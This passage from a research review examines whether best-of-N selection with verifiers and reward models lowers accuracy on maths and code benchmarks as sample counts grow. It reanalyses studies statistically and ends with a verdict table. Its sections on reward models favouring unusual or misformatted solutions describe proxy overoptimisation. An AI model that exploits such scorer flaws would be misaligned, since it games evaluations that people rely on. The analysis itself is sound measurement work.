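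Resampling the problems avoids both faults. Gui and colleagues draw 500 problems at random, with replacement, from the original 500, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep every solution to each problem they draw, recompute the curve, and repeat this 2,000 times. Because each problem has its own pool of solutions, the variation between problems already includes the chance variation from sampling those solutions. It does not include differences between training runs of the verifier. Measuring those would require training several verifiers.

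#### Choosing the peak afterwards

Researchers usually take the highest point on the measured curve as the peak and measure the fall from there. This exaggerates the fall, because the highest point is partly high by luck. Suppose the true curve is flat and an experimenter measures it at ten values of N, each with an independent error of 1 point. The highest measurement will be about 1.5 points above the truth on average, so the experimenter will report an average fall of about 1.5 points even though accuracy hasn't fallen. In practice, errors at neighbouring values of N are correlated, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it.

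One solution is to locate the peak on half of the problems and measure the fall on the other half. Another is to make the confidence interval wide enough to hold for every possible peak at once. A 95% interval for a single planned comparison extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For ten independent comparisons, each interval would have to extend 2.80 standard errors. Gui and colleagues calculate the width from their resampled curves and call a downturn supported only if the whole interval for the fall lies above zero.

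### A plateau up to 10,000 samples

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write 10,000 solutions per problem, far more than the 400 at which accuracy peaked in the 2021 study. They used 128 random problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, and tried three ways of choosing an answer: majority voting, best-of-N with the reward model ArmoRM, and a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores.

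All three methods improved at first and then levelled off. The plateau came at around 100 samples according to the body of the paper, or several hundred according to the abstract. Coverage kept rising and eventually passed 95%. For the 8-billion-parameter generator on MATH, it rose from 82.9% at N = 100 to 98.4% at N = 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that gained the most went from 40.50% to 41.41%, a difference of about one problem out of 128.

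Correct answers reached by luck don't seem to explain the plateau. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller generator's GSM8K solutions that the grader had marked correct, and the reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them. This was also true on problems the generator rarely solved, so a good verifier would have had sound solutions to find. ArmoRM apparently could not pick out correct solutions that appeared only once in hundreds of attempts.

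The experiment provides good evidence that extra samples stopped helping, but weaker evidence that they didn't lower accuracy. With 128 problems, a drop of two or three points would be hard to tell from chance. The published error bars come from 100 subsets of the same pool, so they can't show whether a drop that small is real. The average may also hide a drop on the easier problems.

One of the 128 GSM8K problems has a wrong answer key. In the problem, Johnny's father loses $5 on one race, wins $11 on the next, and then loses 1.5 times as much as he won, or $16.50. His average loss is $3.50 a race, but the key lists $3. The larger generator never produced the key's answer in 10,000 attempts. Each problem accounts for 0.8 points of accuracy on this test set.

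The selection rule is also somewhat unclear. The main text describes ordinary best-of-N, but an appendix describes summing the scores of solutions with the same final answer, as Uesato and colleagues did. Summing could make any decline smaller.

Huang and colleagues tested ArmoRM with other generators up to N = 8,192, and accuracy ended well above the single-sample level every time. Neither group reports a downturn for this reward model. These results make it less likely that best-of-N with a learned scorer always declines within a few thousand samples. They don't contradict the 2021 result, which came from a different kind of scorer and a much weaker generator.

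### Sixteen curves up to 256 samples

Gui and colleagues ran the most careful test, in October 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of the 500 MATH-500 problems and 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Four public reward models then scored the same answers: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 1, 3 and 4 billion parameters, and Tulu-3, with 8 billion. Each model scored the answers twice, once with the question included, as usual, and once without it.

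The table shows where each curve peaked and how far accuracy had fallen by N = 256, in percentage points, with the 95% interval in brackets. A dash means accuracy was highest at N = 256.

| Benchmark and reward model | Peak N, with question | Fall, with question | Peak N, answer only | Fall, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Skywork 1B | 24 | 0.49 (−1.80 to 2.78) | 24 | 1.09 (−1.41 to 3.60) |
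| MATH-500, Skywork 3B | 160 | 0.14 (−0.87 to 1.15) | 256 | – |
| MATH-500, Skywork 4B | 256 | – | 256 | – |
| MATH-500, Tulu-3 8B | 64 | 0.51 (−1.18 to 2.20) | 4 | 5.97 (3.16 to 8.78) |
| GSM8K, Skywork 1B | 12 | 0.70 (−0.26 to 1.67) | 8 | 0.46 (−0.53 to 1.45) |
| GSM8K, Skywork 3B | 12 | 0.50 (−0.38 to 1.38) | 12 | 0.42 (−0.64 to 1.49) |
| GSM8K, Skywork 4B | 24 | 0.28 (−0.44 to 1.00) | 32 | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.87) |
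| GSM8K, Tulu-3 8B | 16 | 0.31 (−0.64 to 1.26) | 4 | 0.16 (−1.05 to 1.36) |

With the question included, no curve has a statistically supported downturn. Seven of the eight peaked before N = 256, but this is weak evidence of a decline because a flat curve with noise will usually have its highest point somewhere in the middle, and a fall measured from that point can't be negative. All the curves on a benchmark also share the same answers, so they are not independent evidence.

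The experiment could have missed a loss of up to 1.7 points on GSM8K and 2.8 points on MATH-500, the largest losses the intervals allow. A loss of half a point could be real in any of the seven cases. A loss as large as the 7.7 points that Yu, Wu and Block reported for an OpenAssistant reward model would have been obvious.

#### The one clear downturn

When Tulu-3 was given the answers without the questions, its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 and then fell 6.0 points by N = 256, a net loss of about 30 problems. The share of right answers among the top 1% of solutions by score was 3.1 points below the generator's average, compared with 5.4 points above it when the questions were included.

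Removing the question wasn't enough by itself to cause the decline. Gui and colleagues replaced the question with "[Question omitted]" but kept the usual layout, in which a user asks and the model replies. Accuracy then peaked at N = 96 and fell by only 0.8 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.3. When each answer was paired with the wrong question, accuracy peaked at N = 16 and fell by 1.0 point, also too small to count as a decline. In the answer-only test, the solution had appeared as the user's own message, a layout that reward models don't normally see, and this probably contributed to the decline.

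Grading may also have contributed. The grader looked for a final answer in a box, as is usual on MATH. In the failing condition, boxed answers were 2.6 points less common among the top 1% of solutions than among the rest. If the grader marked unboxed answers wrong, this could account for much of the 3.1-point deficit. The top solutions were also slightly shorter than the others, so a simple bias towards long solutions can't explain the deficit.

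The Tulu-3 result shows that accuracy on competition problems can start to fall at a very small N, and that the statistical test can detect the fall. But the reward model was given its input in a way that nobody would normally use. On GSM8K, the same change of input caused no statistically supported fall.

#### What the experiment leaves out

Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem, fewer than the 400 at which accuracy peaked in 2021, so even the 2021 verifier might not have shown a decline in this range. They also tested no step-level verifiers. Their four scorers are general-purpose reward models, whereas the 2021 verifier was an outcome verifier trained on the generator's own solutions.

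The sampling method may have hidden some errors as well. At each step, the generator chose only among the likeliest tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. This excluded the rarest continuations and perhaps some of the odd solutions that a reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which produces more unusual solutions than the 0.8 used here.

### Failures in code but not in mathematics

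Gui and colleagues also reanalysed Frick and colleagues' published data, which had 32 responses per problem and covered 13 reward models in five subjects. They counted each of the 65 combinations of model and subject as a tail failure if the four highest-scoring responses were right less often than the average response.

There were six tail failures, all on MBPP Plus. On MATH, the four samples that each of the 13 reward models ranked highest were correct more often than average. On MBPP Plus, only Eurus-RM-7B had a supported rise and fall. Its accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32, with an interval from 1.8 to 10.0. Three other reward models lowered accuracy from the second sample onwards, so their curves did not rise before falling. At N = 32, they were between 7.6 and 17.1 points below the accuracy of a single sample.

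The absence of failures on MATH would mean little if the method couldn't detect them there. As a check, Gui and colleagues included a scorer that simply prefers longer responses. This scorer had a tail failure in all five subjects, and limiting N significantly improved its results on MATH. The method can therefore detect at least a very bad scorer on mathematics.

The top four of 32 responses make up the top eighth of the scores, which mainly determines accuracy at around N = 8. Checking only the top two didn't produce a failure on MATH either, but those still cover about 6% of the scores, so a fault in the top 1% could easily go unnoticed. The reanalysis therefore extends the earlier finding to more reward models but to fewer samples, and it doesn't test for declines that begin at several hundred samples.

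### The OpenAssistant reward models

The decline that Huang and colleagues found on GSM8K with an OpenAssistant reward model has the best support from a second experiment. Yu, Wu and Block saw accuracy rise and then fall on the same benchmark with a different OpenAssistant model. Their experiment tested the same claim but did not exactly repeat the first one, and the two groups share an author, Adam Block.

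The second result is less precise than its published error bars suggest. The published accuracy at N = 512 is 71.5%, plus or minus 0.3 points, but that interval comes from only three resampling runs. The limited number of problems alone would give a margin of about 2.4 points either way. Even so, the decline is too large to be due to chance.

Yu, Wu and Block also tried another way to choose among the same generator's solutions. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to the generator's ordinary solutions, so a solution with a poor prediction is probably unusual. When they chose the most ordinary solution, ignoring the reward model's score, accuracy peaked at 81.3% and was 80.3% at N = 512. The pool therefore still had plenty of correct answers that the grader could read, but selection by the reward model's score was missing them.

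This control does not separate mathematical mistakes from formatting ones, because an ordinary solution is also more likely to follow the required format. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond and David, which is 100 pounds. One of the highest-scoring of 1,000 solutions halves David's amount instead of Sarah's and answers 50. It also omits the required marker before its final answer, so it would have been marked wrong even if it had answered 100.

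The two newest studies, which both tested Skywork's 1-billion-parameter reward model, come closest to contradicting each other. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator, Yu, Wu and Block report that accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as N grew to 512. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gui and colleagues found a fall of only 0.7 points by N = 256, which could be due to chance. The generators, answer formats and largest N all differ, so both results may be right.

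### A verdict on each decline

No later result strictly contradicts a reported decline, because every conflicting result comes from a different set-up. In the table, "repeated" means a second experiment showed a similar decline with other models, and "open" means the available results don't settle whether the decline holds up.

| Reported decline | Closest other result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues: outcome verifier on GSM8K, after N = 400 | Snell and colleagues report a similar fall on MATH, but Lightman and colleagues report no overall fall there | Similar decline seen once, no known exact repeat |
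| Lightman and colleagues: outcome verifier on the easiest MATH problems | The scored solutions are public, so others can check | Open |
| Shao and colleagues: 7-billion-parameter verifiers, within N = 256 | The Qwen team's results for a public Math-Shepherd verifier are mixed and use other problems | Open |
| Wang and colleagues: several PaLM 2 verifiers, within N = 128 | None with matching verifiers | Open |
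| Hosseini and colleagues: outcome verifier, no useful gain after N = 4 | Yu, Gao and Wang found gains up to N = 100 with the same base model but different training | Different result, set-ups don't match |
| Snell and colleagues: best-of-N with an outcome verifier, high budgets | Lightman and colleagues' outcome verifier, with no overall fall up to N = 1,860 | Open |
| Huang and colleagues: OpenAssistant model on GSM8K | Yu, Wu and Block found a 7.7-point fall with another OpenAssistant model | Repeated, with one author in common |
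| Huang and colleagues: OpenAssistant model on MATH | Yu, Wu and Block found a 3-point fall, perhaps partly due to answer format | Weakly repeated |
| Yu, Wu and Block: two small Skywork models on GSM8K | Gui and colleagues found no supported fall for one of them, up to N = 256 | Not confirmed, set-ups don't match |
| Kim and colleagues: earlier peaks with less training data | Aouad and colleagues' experiment, mostly outside mathematics | Open for mathematics |
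| Small language models trained to judge MATH solutions | None with matching models | Open |
| Snell and colleagues: beam search on easy problems | Hugging Face found beam search weak on easier problems, which need not mean that accuracy fell | Open |
| Yu, Li and Wang: choosing among more partial solutions | None with a matching set-up | Open |
| Gui and colleagues: Tulu-3 on MATH-500, answers only | No supported fall in the same paper when a placeholder replaced the question | Specific to an unusual input |
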